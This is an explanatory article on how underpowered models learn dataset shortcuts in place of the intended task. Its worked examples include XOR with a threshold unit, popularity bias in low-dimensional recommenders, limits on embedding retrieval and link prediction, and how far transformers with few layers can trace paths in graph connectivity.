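# Shortcut exploitation by underpowered models: how limited capacity makes a model learn dataset biases instead of the intended task

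## Capacity, shortcuts and scores above chance

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that scores well on a task without doing the task. For example, a program for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays can do well by recognising which hospital took the picture, if some hospitals see much more pneumonia than others. Many well-known examples involve large networks that may have had the capacity to learn a better rule. A small model can learn a shortcut for a different reason, which is that it may be too small to compute the intended rule under any setting of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It will usually still beat random guessing, because training moves it towards the best rule it can express. That rule depends on the data, including any coincidental patterns in it.

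### Tasks, losses and baselines

The intended task is the function the designer wants the model to compute on every valid input, including unusual ones. Designers can seldom write this function down, so they collect example inputs with their correct answers, called labels. The training distribution is the probability distribution those examples come from. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For a yes-or-no question, it can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

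*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes the standard procedure for medical researchers, which is to choose, from a family of candidate functions, the one with the smallest average loss on the available examples. That average is used to estimate the expected loss on unseen patients, and it is a poor estimate if those patients come from a different population.

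A model's capacity is the set of functions it can represent. The number of layers, neurons and parameters limits this set, as does the embedding dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each word or item. A model is underpowered for a task if the intended function lies outside the set, so the same model can be underpowered for one task but not for another.

Interpreting a score requires a reference point. Chance level is the score of uniform random guessing, which is 50% with two possible answers and 10% with ten. The majority baseline is the score of always giving the most common answer. If nine emails in ten are legitimate, a spam filter that marks every email as legitimate scores 90%.

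The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes the possible rules as nested sets. Some rules fit the training examples, and some of those also fit new examples from the same distribution (in-distribution data). Fewer still also work on data drawn from a different distribution (out-of-distribution data), and the intended solution is among these. A shortcut is a rule that works on in-distribution data but fails on out-of-distribution data.

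Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to classify by position. Training did not penalize this, since shape, position and even the number of white pixels (moons were smaller) all gave the right answers.

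*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives one candidate, which divides the input into a core part and a spurious part and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it carries no such information once the model is in use.

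This definition leaves out the case that matters most for small models. If the labels are free of noise and the core part determines the answer, nothing else can add information, so by this definition there is no spurious part to rely on. But a model that cannot process the core part may still gain a lot of accuracy from some other regularity. It is safer to define a shortcut by its behaviour, as a rule that scores well on the training distribution without computing the intended function, and that fails on inputs where its output differs from that function's.

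### The best function in the class

The intended function is g, the set of functions the model can represent is F, and the distribution of inputs is P. The expected loss of a candidate f is the average loss between f(x) and g(x) over inputs x from P.

Suppose first that g is in F and the labels have no noise. Then g has zero loss at every input, so it has zero expected loss under every P. This makes g an optimal choice no matter how skewed the data are.

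This still holds when the answers are noisy, provided the model outputs probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed answer. At each input x, any other set of probabilities gives a higher average loss than the true set. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true probabilities therefore also minimize the loss averaged over any distribution of inputs. Tian (2024) gives this derivation in *Lecture 3* of a Columbia University course.

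Now take g out of F. Every candidate is wrong somewhere. With a loss of 1 per error, the expected loss of f is just the probability, under P, of the inputs on which f and g disagree. Minimising the loss therefore means choosing the rule whose mistakes are rarest in the data. Change P, and a different rule can come out best. (It need not: if F holds a single function, that function is best under any P. In any richer class the winner usually does change.)

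Statisticians worked this out well before deep learning. They call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside its class, and they call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer does not. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira studied how to weight training examples when the population has a different mix of inputs from the sample. For a misspecified model and a large sample, the best weight is the ratio of an input's density in the population to its density in the sample, while a correctly specified model does best with no weighting. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, state that covariate shift matters for fitting only when the model is too simple to express the target.

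*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a fitted quantity, such as a slope, as well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs.

For example, the best straight-line fit to y = x² has slope 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, even though the curve is the same. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, describe how this can mislead an analyst. Suppose the same curve relates income to education for men and women, but the two groups have different amounts of education. Straight-line fits to the two groups will have different slopes, and the analyst may conclude that education affects men's and women's incomes differently.

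Dockès and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they predicted whether participants in the UK Biobank health study smoked. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000, sometimes with a different mix of ages. Gradient boosting, a flexible method, beat a linear model whether or not the ages differed. Reweighting the training examples to better match the test population helped the linear model but hurt gradient boosting. This is roughly what we would expect from Shimodaira's result, although nobody knows whether gradient boosting could represent the true function.

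A bigger model is not always the remedy. Sugiyama and colleagues warned that a very complex model has a large variance, meaning its fit varies greatly with the particular sample.

### XOR with one threshold unit

Exclusive or (XOR) is the smallest case that shows all this. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model is a single linear threshold unit, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Training can set the weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b to any values.

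No setting of the weights works, because w₁ would have to be both positive and negative. When x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 must raise the output, so w₁ must be positive. When x₂ is 1, the same change must lower the output, so w₁ must be negative. Mukund (2026) gives this argument in a lecture that credits the observation to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969.

According to the textbook chapter *The XOR Problem*, a threshold unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen functions of two binary inputs, all except XOR and its opposite. Every threshold unit therefore gets at least one of XOR's four input pairs wrong, and four of the rules it can compute get exactly one wrong. OR ("at least one input is 1") is wrong only on (1,1), and NAND ("not both are 1") only on (0,0). The rule "x₁ and not x₂" is wrong only on (0,1), and "x₂ and not x₁" only on (1,0).

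The unit's best possible accuracy is therefore 1 minus the probability of the rarest input pair, and the best rule is the one that gets only that pair wrong. If P(0,0) = 0.15, P(0,1) = P(1,0) = 0.4 and P(1,1) = 0.05, the rarest pair is (1,1), so OR is best, with 95% accuracy. If the two small probabilities are swapped, the rarest pair is (0,0), so NAND is best, also with 95%. The task and the model are the same in both cases, but moving ten percentage points of probability from one uncommon input to the other changes what the unit learns.

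The table gives the accuracy of several rules on four input distributions. In the third distribution, P(0,0) = P(1,0) = 0.45 and P(0,1) = P(1,1) = 0.05.

| Rule | (1,1) rarest | (0,0) rarest | x₂ seldom 1 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy x₁ | 55% | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| OR | 95% | 85% | 95% | 75% |
| NAND | 85% | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| XOR (out of reach) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

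Reweighting the data to make the four pairs equally common still leaves the unit with a wrong rule. Four such rules tie at 75% accuracy, and training ends up with one of them.

### Where a score above chance comes from

A score of 95% is far above the chance level of 50% in every column, but some or all of the difference may come from dataset biases rather than from learning the intended task.

Some shortcuts come from unbalanced labels. A model that always answers 1 ignores both inputs but still scores 80% in the first two columns, because 80% of the labels there are 1. This shortcut is easy to detect by comparing a model's score with the majority baseline.

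That comparison doesn't help in the third column, where exactly half the labels are 1. There, x₂ is 0 in nine examples out of ten, and whenever x₂ is 0 the answer equals x₁, so copying x₁ scores 90%. The score comes from a correlated cue, since x₁ alone predicts the answer in this dataset but not in the task itself. On uniform inputs, x₁ alone carries no information about XOR, and copying it scores 50%.

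The pneumonia detector works the same way on a larger scale. Geirhos and colleagues describe how it learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and then based its predictions largely on the hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

OR, by contrast, still scores 75% on uniform inputs, where the labels are balanced and neither input helps by itself, because it gets three of XOR's four cases right. This makes it a partial solution, a rule that computes part of the intended function and keeps some of its score after the data is rebalanced. It is also a shortcut in the first column, where it scores 95% but always fails on (1,1).

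A single score combines these sources. OR scores 95% in the first column, but a rule that ignores the input could score 80%, and the other 15 points come from getting (0,0) right. Working out this breakdown takes other measurements, such as the score of a deliberately weak baseline or the score on a conflict set, which contains test items on which the suspected shortcut and the task give different answers. Here the conflict set is the single pair (1,1), and OR scores zero on it.

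### Two causes of shortcuts

Adding a hidden layer of two units between the inputs and the output is enough to solve XOR. The first unit computes OR, firing when x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5. The second computes NAND, firing when x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5. The output unit fires only if both do, which happens when exactly one input is 1. A companion chapter, *Breaking Through*, states that one hidden unit would be too few. It would pass on a single bit, which the output unit could only copy, flip or ignore, so the network could still compute only the original fourteen functions.

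The single unit learned a shortcut because it could not represent the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports a similar effect in small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Training them on graphs whose paths are too long for their capacity pushes them towards a heuristic.

If the larger network is trained on data in which (1,1) never occurs, OR and XOR agree on every example it sees. Both rules score 100%, and no loss computed on those examples can separate them. The network can already represent XOR, so adding hidden units would not help it distinguish XOR from the simpler rule, OR.

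The same can happen by chance. If (1,1) has probability 0.05, about 36% of samples of twenty examples will not contain it.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) found this second cause in a widely used collection of true and fake news. No publisher in the collection has both true and fake articles, so a rule based on content and a rule based on publisher fit the data equally well. A pretrained transformer, the larger model in the audit, learned the rule based on publisher.

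*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites work by D'Amour and colleagues showing that, in many areas of machine learning, models with equal training performance often behave differently once deployed.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) offers a proof that training favours the shortcut when the shortcut and the intended rule earn similar reward. The result depends largely on the assumption that the shortcut takes far less optimisation effort to learn. How easily a model learns a shortcut also depends on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons, because it is restricted to applying the same small filters all over an image.

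The division into two causes is not quite complete, because it assumes that training finds the best rule available. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues built datasets where training doesn't find that rule. One feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. Another did so 85% of the time, but they made it 64 times stronger in the input. Deep nonlinear networks relied on the stronger, less reliable feature more than an optimal classifier would.

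Those networks could represent the better rule, and the data favoured it. Linear models could also represent it and showed comparatively little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Failure on the conflict set therefore doesn't prove that a model was too small. That requires a proof that no setting of its parameters would do the task, such as the argument about the sign of w₁ for XOR.

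## Too few embedding dimensions: popularity instead of preference

Recommender systems predict which films, songs or products each person will like. Many represent each user and each item as a vector of d numbers. They score a user u and an item v by the inner product of their vectors, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_dv_d, and show each user the items with the highest scores. The intended task is to rank the items by that user's preferences. If d is too small for this, a model can still perform fairly well by showing everyone the most popular items.

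Researchers call these dot-product models. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, point out that they include both matrix factorization, which learns the vectors directly from a table of users and items, and many neural networks. The last layer of a neural network often computes an inner product between the user's vector and one vector per item. In that case the earlier layers only determine the user's vector, so d still limits the rankings the network can produce.

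### One dimension

With d = 1, the model represents each user by a single number u and each item by a single number v, and the score is uv. A positive u ranks the items from largest v to smallest, and a negative u reverses that order. The magnitude of u changes the scores but not the order. So once training has fixed the item numbers, the model can produce only one ranking and its reverse, although even five items, for example, can be ordered in 120 ways.

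Suppose three users like items A, B and E, and a fourth likes C, D and E. A table records each like as 1 and everything else as 0. The model's vectors are the ones that minimize the squared difference between its scores and the table.

The singular value decomposition writes the table as a sum of terms, each made by multiplying one number per user by one number per item, with the largest term first. The first term is the best one-dimensional fit, and the first two together are the best two-dimensional fit. Here the squared sizes of the terms are 6 + √12 ≈ 9.46 and 6 − √12 ≈ 2.54. They add up to 12, the number of ones in the table, so the first term accounts for 9.46/12 = 78.9% of the sum of squared entries. There is no third term, because the table has only two different rows. A two-dimensional model therefore fits the table exactly, and a plot of its vectors would show the two kinds of user.

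These are the scores from the one-dimensional fit:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like the item | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Score for each of the first three users | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| Score for the fourth user | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The items are ranked by popularity for every user: E, then A and B tied, then C and D tied. The fourth user's scores are lower but have the same order. If the system recommends three items to each user, all four users see E, A and B, and 10 of the 12 recommendations (83%) are right, compared with 60% for random lists. But the errors all fall on the fourth user, who gets only one right recommendation out of three, which is worse than random.

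The ranking depends on which users are in the data. If three users liked C, D and E and only one liked A, B and E, the same procedure would rank C and D above A and B. If the original model served equal numbers of both kinds of user, 67% of its recommendations would be right, compared with 60% for random recommendations, and it would do better only because everyone likes E.

A one-dimensional model could have given all four users the right lists. It could assign 1 to A and B, 0 to E, and −1 to C and D, with 1 for the first three users and −1 for the fourth. The fourth user would then see the reverse order, with C, D and E at the top. However, this solution gives E a score of 0 for everyone, and even with the best scaling it accounts for only a third of the sum of squared entries, so least-squares training produces the popularity order instead. The same happens with any table of likes. Because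 the table has no negative entries, a best one-dimensional fit needs no negative numbers either, and the reverse ranking goes unused.

So one dimension is too few to reproduce this table, but enough to pick each user's three favourite items. The model learned popularity because it was small and its loss rewarded reproducing the table.

### How many rankings fit in d dimensions

Ohsaka and Togashi calculated how quickly the number of possible rankings grows with d. They fixed the vectors of n items and counted the different ordered top-K lists that user vectors could produce.

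A user ranks item i above item j if the inner product of u with vᵢ − vⱼ is positive. The boundary between positive and negative values passes through the origin, and it is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Each pair of items has one boundary, and together the boundaries cut the space into regions. All user vectors in the same region give the same ranking, so the number of possible rankings is the number of regions.

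With m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items, a standard result in geometry puts the number of regions at no more than

2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For d = 1 this equals 2, the one ranking and its reverse. For four items in two dimensions it equals 12, half of the 24 possible orders. For five items in two dimensions it is 20 out of 120.

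The formula never exceeds n^(2d), and there are at most n^K ordered lists of K items, so the number of representable top-K lists is at most n^min(K, 2d). Ohsaka and Togashi prove that, with well-chosen item vectors, the number of representable top-d lists grows as n to a power proportional to d. Each added dimension can therefore multiply the number of possible rankings.

This bound has little relevance to the models people use. If K is no larger than 2d, it reduces to n^K, which is no restriction. For example, it doesn't limit how many different 50-item lists a model with 64 dimensions can produce. The bound also doesn't show which rankings a model cannot produce, so it cannot by itself explain why small models favour popular items.

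For that, Ohsaka and Togashi have a separate argument. Suppose a user ranks the popular items p₁, p₂ and so on above an obscure item l. Now take any item whose vector has the form

s = l + λ₁(p₁ − l) + λ₂(p₂ − l) + …,

where none of the λ's is negative. Taking the inner product with u gives

u·s = u·l + λ₁(u·p₁ − u·l) + λ₂(u·p₂ − u·l) + ….

Every bracket is positive, so any s of this form scores at least as high as l for this user. The vectors of this form fill a cone with its tip at l, and adding popular items can enlarge the cone but never shrink it.

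In one dimension, the cone contains every number above l. Higher dimensions leave more room outside it. To estimate how much, Ohsaka and Togashi treat the cone as round with a fixed angle and assume the item vector points in a random direction. The probability that the item falls inside the cone then shrinks exponentially as d grows. Trained item vectors do not point in random directions, so this result is a reason to expect less popularity bias with more dimensions, but it can't be used to estimate how much less.

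### Measurements on real data

Ohsaka and Togashi tested this with implicit alternating least squares, a widely used form of matrix factorization. For each of three datasets, they repeatedly doubled the embedding dimension within a given range.

| Dataset | Items | Dimensions tried |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 20M (films) | 20,108 | 64 to 4,096 |
| Million Song Dataset | 41,140 | 64 to 4,096 |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 3,423 | 8 to 512 |

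They measured accuracy by recall, which is roughly the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top K recommendations. They measured popularity bias by how often the recommended items occur in the training data, on average.

On all three datasets, the models with the fewest dimensions had lower recall and recommended items that were much more popular, especially at the top of the list. More dimensions did not always reduce the bias. On MovieLens, popularity bias was lowest at 512 dimensions, while recall kept improving until about 1,024. On the Million Song Dataset, the model with the best recall also had the least popularity bias. Ohsaka and Togashi suggest that MovieLens differs because its popularity distribution is more skewed, which makes it harder to combine high accuracy with low bias.

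They also measured catalog coverage (the share of all items that appear in at least one user's top K) and how evenly the recommendations were spread over the items. They tested many training settings for each dimension on MovieLens and Epinions. Models with more dimensions could reach higher coverage and a more even spread.

Some pairs of models had almost the same recall but very different coverage. A developer who compares only recall might reasonably choose the smaller model because it needs less memory, and unknowingly end up with a system that never shows most users anything obscure. Similarly, someone who sees only the 83% in the four-user example would miss that one user gets a worse list than random.

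The difference can grow once the system is in use, because users mostly respond to what it shows them. To simulate this, Ohsaka and Togashi started with half of each user's recorded likes. They trained a model, had it recommend 50 new items to every user, added those the user was known to like, and trained again on the larger dataset. They repeated this on MovieLens and the Million Song Dataset.

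Models with more dimensions discovered more of the hidden likes, and the gap was largest when the researchers counted by item instead of by user. On the Million Song Dataset, the 64-dimensional model collected data from most users, but on only a small share of the songs. On MovieLens, the models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than the 64-dimensional one in the first round and better in the following rounds. Standard academic tests simulate only the first round, so anyone relying on them would have picked the wrong model.

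### Popularity as a direction

More recently, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for popularity inside the trained vectors. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, they trained three kinds of recommender on three datasets and applied the singular value decomposition to the scores. The cosine similarity between the item numbers in the first term and the items' popularity counts was above 0.98 in nearly every case they list, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. In the four-user example it is 0.99.

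They then varied d for matrix factorization on MovieLens. With fewer dimensions, the first term made up a larger share of the scores, and the recommended items were more popular. This happens because a smaller d keeps the first term and removes the later ones, which carry the differences between users. In the four-user example, the first term accounts for 78.9% of the squared scores in the two-dimensional fit and 100% in the one-dimensional fit.

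A model's recommendations can be much more skewed toward popular items than its training data. In the Douban dataset, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of interactions. A matrix factorization model trained on it gave those items more than 99.7% of its recommendation slots.

Lin and colleagues' proof assumes that item popularity follows a power law, in which the count falls as a fixed power of the item's rank. Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, drops this assumption and shows that the first term may match popularity less closely under other distributions. Popularity can instead be spread over the first several terms, so a one-dimensional fit may not reproduce the popularity order as exactly.

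It is unclear how much of the bias comes from d, because Lin and colleagues found that training by gradient descent has a similar effect to cutting dimensions. The first term grows quickly, while the others grow slowly, and many are still far from their final size when training stops. Popularity bias was therefore worst early in training and then declined. A model with plenty of dimensions can behave like a smaller one if it has not trained for long enough.

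Peng, Sugiyama and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Embedding Spectrum for Recommendation*, measured how many dimensions trained models use. Their measure, the effective rank, equals d if the vectors spread equally in all directions and 1 if they all lie along one line. On data from the review site Yelp, the effective rank started near d, fell sharply early in training, and recovered only partially. Training pulls users' vectors towards those of the items they chose, which tends to collapse all the vectors together. Pushing users' vectors away from those of other items only partly prevents this. Peng and colleagues conclude that the collapse reduces the model's capacity, so a trained model may have fewer useful dimensions than d suggests.

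Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that too few dimensions aren't the only cause of popularity bias, in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*. They define a popularity direction as the difference between the average vector of the most popular items and that of the least popular. In a model trained on a MovieLens dataset, an item's position along this direction correlated at 0.99 with its popularity.

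Liu and colleagues attribute this to Bayesian personalized ranking, a common loss that trains a model to rank the items a user has chosen above those the user hasn't. During training, each user who chose an item pulls its vector towards their own. A popular item has many different users, so their combined effect is to move its vector strongly towards the average user, while a niche item's vector moves towards the more specific tastes of its few fans.

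To correct the bias, they kept the item vectors fixed and adjusted each user's vector along two directions, the popularity direction and one based on that user's favourite items. They tried this on five kinds of model, all with 64 dimensions. On the shopping dataset Tmall, the average popularity of the top ten recommendations fell by 21% to 47%, and accuracy rose for every model. For matrix factorization, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct item) rose from 0.0599 to 0.0677.

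The corrected models still had 64 dimensions and the same item vectors, so 64 dimensions were enough to represent rankings that were more accurate and less dominated by popular items. The original training had not produced those rankings. At least part of the popularity bias in these models was therefore a failure of training, as with Hermann and colleagues' networks that relied on the stronger but less reliable feature.

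If every user's vector moves by the same amount in the popularity direction, the same items rise for everyone, but the differences between users' vectors stay the same. In *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback*, Medepalli (2026) therefore subtracted the average user vector before measuring the spread of users' vectors in a 64-dimensional model on MovieLens-25M.

Over 50 rounds of recommending and retraining, with settings that gave usable recommendations, this measure of spread shrank by only 1.75%. The similarity between different users' lists fell from about 0.11 to between 0.07 and 0.08. These results do not contradict Ohsaka and Togashi's retraining experiment, which compared different dimensions and measured which items the system collected data on. Medepalli's experiment also had little power to detect further harm to niche items, because the model had stopped recommending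 them entirely by the third round.

### A test where popularity doesn't help

Search engines also use dot-product models, with queries in place of users and documents in place of items. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions such a model needs if any set of k documents could be the right answer to some query.

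Their proof uses vectors of length 1 and requires every right document to outscore every wrong one by at least 2γ. Under this condition, the vectors of two queries with different answers must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors then cannot overlap, and only a limited number of them fit in d dimensions. With n documents, this gives

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 52 dimensions for all sets of 10 and 425 for all sets of 100.

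Weller and colleagues note that without the required gap between scores, a construction published by Alon, Frankl and Rödl in 1985 needs at most 2k dimensions, or 2k + 1 for vectors of length 1, however many documents there are. But the construction generally needs infinitely precise numbers, so it is no use in practice.

A dataset called LIMIT tests real models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?" Each query has exactly two right answers, all drawn from the same 46 documents. That is enough because 46 documents form 1,035 pairs, slightly more than the 1,000 queries. A smaller version of LIMIT contains only those 46 documents.

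The table shows recall as a percentage. Weller and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions by cutting off the ends of the vectors, which worsens the performance of models not trained for it.

| Model | Small version, top 10, 32 dimensions | Small version, top 10, 512 dimensions | Small version, top 10, 4,096 dimensions | Full version, top 100, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 31.4 | 61.8 | 90.0 | 18.9 |
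| GritLM | 33.5 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 12.9 |
| E5-Mistral | 32.6 | 54.7 | 68.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 30.6 | 43.7 | 52.3 | 4.8 |

On the small version of LIMIT, a random list of ten documents would contain 22% of the right answers on average. Google's Gemini embedding model scored 23% when cut to two dimensions and 22% when cut to four, which is about chance. In the four-user example, a one-dimensional model scored well above chance by recommending popular items. That shortcut doesn't work on LIMIT because its queries use nearly every pair of the 46 documents, so each document is a right answer about equally often. Returning the same ten documents every time would also score about 22%.

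The larger models struggled mostly to learn a general way to place the documents, not because they had too few dimensions. For the 46 documents, the formula above requires only three dimensions at γ = 0.1. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough to get every pair right. They also trained a language model on LIMIT's own test queries, and it reached 85.5% recall in the top 2 with only 32 dimensions. But training on similar examples with different attributes raised recall in the top 10 to at most 2.8%.

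BM25, a traditional method that matches keywords, found 93.6% of the right answers in the top 100 on the full version. It has in effect one dimension for each word, which gives it plenty of capacity, but it still depends on a regularity of the dataset, that the query and the document use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%.

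### Finding the width at which a task fails

The directly optimized vectors are also a useful toy model because they remove the difficulties of language. For each embedding dimension d from 4 to 45, Weller and colleagues gave every document and every pair of documents its own vector, then trained the vectors so that each pair's vector ranked its two documents above all others. They added documents until training could no longer get every pair right.

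| Dimensions | Number of documents at which training first failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 32 | 296 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extrapolated to 1,024 dimensions, it predicts failure at about 4 million documents, but that is far outside the measured range.

The failures also don't prove that the vectors lacked capacity. The 1985 construction shows that five dimensions are enough for pairs of any number of documents if the numbers are precise enough. Weller and colleagues report that Bangachev and colleagues needed fewer dimensions with a different loss and no required gap between scores. The table therefore shows what one training method could achieve at each width. It records only whether training got every pair right, not which pairs a slightly too narrow model would get wrong. Popularity could not have helped such a model,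 because every document belongs to the same number of pairs.

### Rank limits in link prediction

The same limits apply to link prediction models, which fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph. The graph stores facts as triples, such as a drug, the relation "treats" and a disease. Given the first two parts, the model ranks all the entities in the graph as candidates for the third, usually by an inner product.

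*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) proves that a model needs at least n − 1 dimensions to produce every possible ranking of n entities. With one dimension and three entities, only two of the six rankings are possible. Real graphs have tens of thousands of entities or more, so no practical model meets this requirement.

A particular graph needs far fewer dimensions. If no query has more than c right answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to rank every right answer above every wrong one. For FB15k-237, a common benchmark with 14,541 entities, this bound is 8,729 dimensions, and arranging the entities more cleverly reduces it to 1,185. Fewer may be enough, but training may not find a solution even when one exists.

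Badreddine and colleagues found little sign of a limit on FB15k-237, where the best standard model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.321 with 200 dimensions and 0.331 with 1,000. On three larger and denser graphs, they improved average accuracy at 1,000 dimensions by replacing the output layer with one that combines several sets of scores nonlinearly. This change removes the rank limit without adding dimensions.

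On a biomedical graph with 93,773 entities, more than half of the improvement came from the extra processing inside the new layer rather than from removing the rank limit. A standard model called DistMult scored 0.801 with 1,000 dimensions, and the new layer with four sets of scores raised this to 0.837. With only one set of scores, which leaves the rank limit in place, the new layer reached 0.821.

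## Too few layers: counting edges instead of tracing paths

The number of layers limits how many steps a network can chain together before it answers. Graph connectivity is a good task for studying this limit. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some of them, and the task is to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of edges connects them. A transformer with too few layers can't follow the longest paths, but it can count each node's edges, and in a typical random graph two nodes with many edges are usually connected.

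In *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* (2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues worked out when training produces the path-following algorithm and when it produces the edge count. They revised the paper in February 2026 and presented it at ICML that July as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*.

### Connectivity as a matrix calculation

The input is the adjacency matrix M, which has one row and one column per node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, as if every node had an edge to itself (a self-loop).

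Multiplying M by itself traces paths, because entry (i, j) of M^k counts the k-step walks from i to j. The self-loops let a walk stay at a node for a step, so the entry is positive exactly when the shortest path from i to j has at most k edges. With n nodes, no shortest path has more than n − 1 edges, so the positive entries of M^n correctly identify all the connected pairs.

A smaller power is often enough. Raising M to the power of the graph's diameter solves the task. Ye and colleagues define the diameter as the length of the longest shortest path within any component, where a component is a group of nodes that are all connected to one another by paths.

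They first trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random 20-node graphs, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of appearing. They scored it by exact match, which counts a graph as correct only if the model gets every pair of nodes right. Exact match was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but almost zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (in a clique, an edge joins every pair of nodes). Adding layers and searching over training settings didn't help.

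The failure on cliques is especially odd, because two nodes in these graphs are connected exactly when an edge joins them. A model that copied its input M to its output would therefore score 100%.

A likely reason is that the training graphs looked so different from the test graphs. At 8%, about a fifth of the nodes have no edges, and most of the others tend to belong to one large component. A rule that labels any two nodes as connected if they have enough edges around them will usually be right. The test graphs have two large components, so the same rule wrongly labels nodes in different components as connected.

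### How far L layers reach

To analyse this, Ye and colleagues used a simplified model called a disentangled transformer. It keeps a table h with one row per node, which starts as the identity matrix I and the adjacency matrix M side by side. Each layer calculates

(1/n) × ReLU(h W hᵀ) × h

and appends the result to the table. Here W is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The part inside the ReLU gives every pair of nodes a score, and multiplying by h then adds up the nodes' rows, weighted by those scores. At the end, the model adds all the n × n blocks of the table together. A positive entry means "connected".

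Take one layer and set W to the identity matrix. The scores are then I + M², and the output is

I + M + (I + M + M² + M³)/n.

The highest power is M³, so the model can find paths of up to three edges. For a path of five nodes numbered 1 to 5 in order, the first row of each matrix is as follows.

| From node 1 to node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
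| M³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The model correctly connects node 1 to nodes 2, 3 and 4, but misses node 5, which is four edges away.

Each further layer triples the reach. A second layer starts with rows that cover three steps. It can link nodes six steps apart by comparing two such rows, and adding up the rows extends this to nine. With L layers, the model can therefore solve every graph with a diameter of at most 3^L. In an ordinary graph neural network, where nodes exchange information only with their neighbours, L layers reach only L steps.

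Other weights cannot extend this reach, provided none are negative. For one layer, the reason is fairly simple. Every column of h belongs to a node, and because of the self-loops, a node always has a positive entry in its own columns. If W has a positive weight linking a column of node a to a column of a different node b, then a and b get a positive score in every graph, so the model connects them even when no path joins them. If W has no such weight, two nodes get a positive score only if both are within one step of the same node, so they are at most two steps apart. Adding up the rows extends this limit to three steps. Any choice of non-negative weights therefore either misses paths of four edges or connects nodes that no path joins.

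Ye and colleagues prove the same for any number of layers L, as long as the graph has at least (7/3) × 3^L + 2 nodes. As with XOR and the single threshold unit, the limit comes from the model's capacity, not its training.

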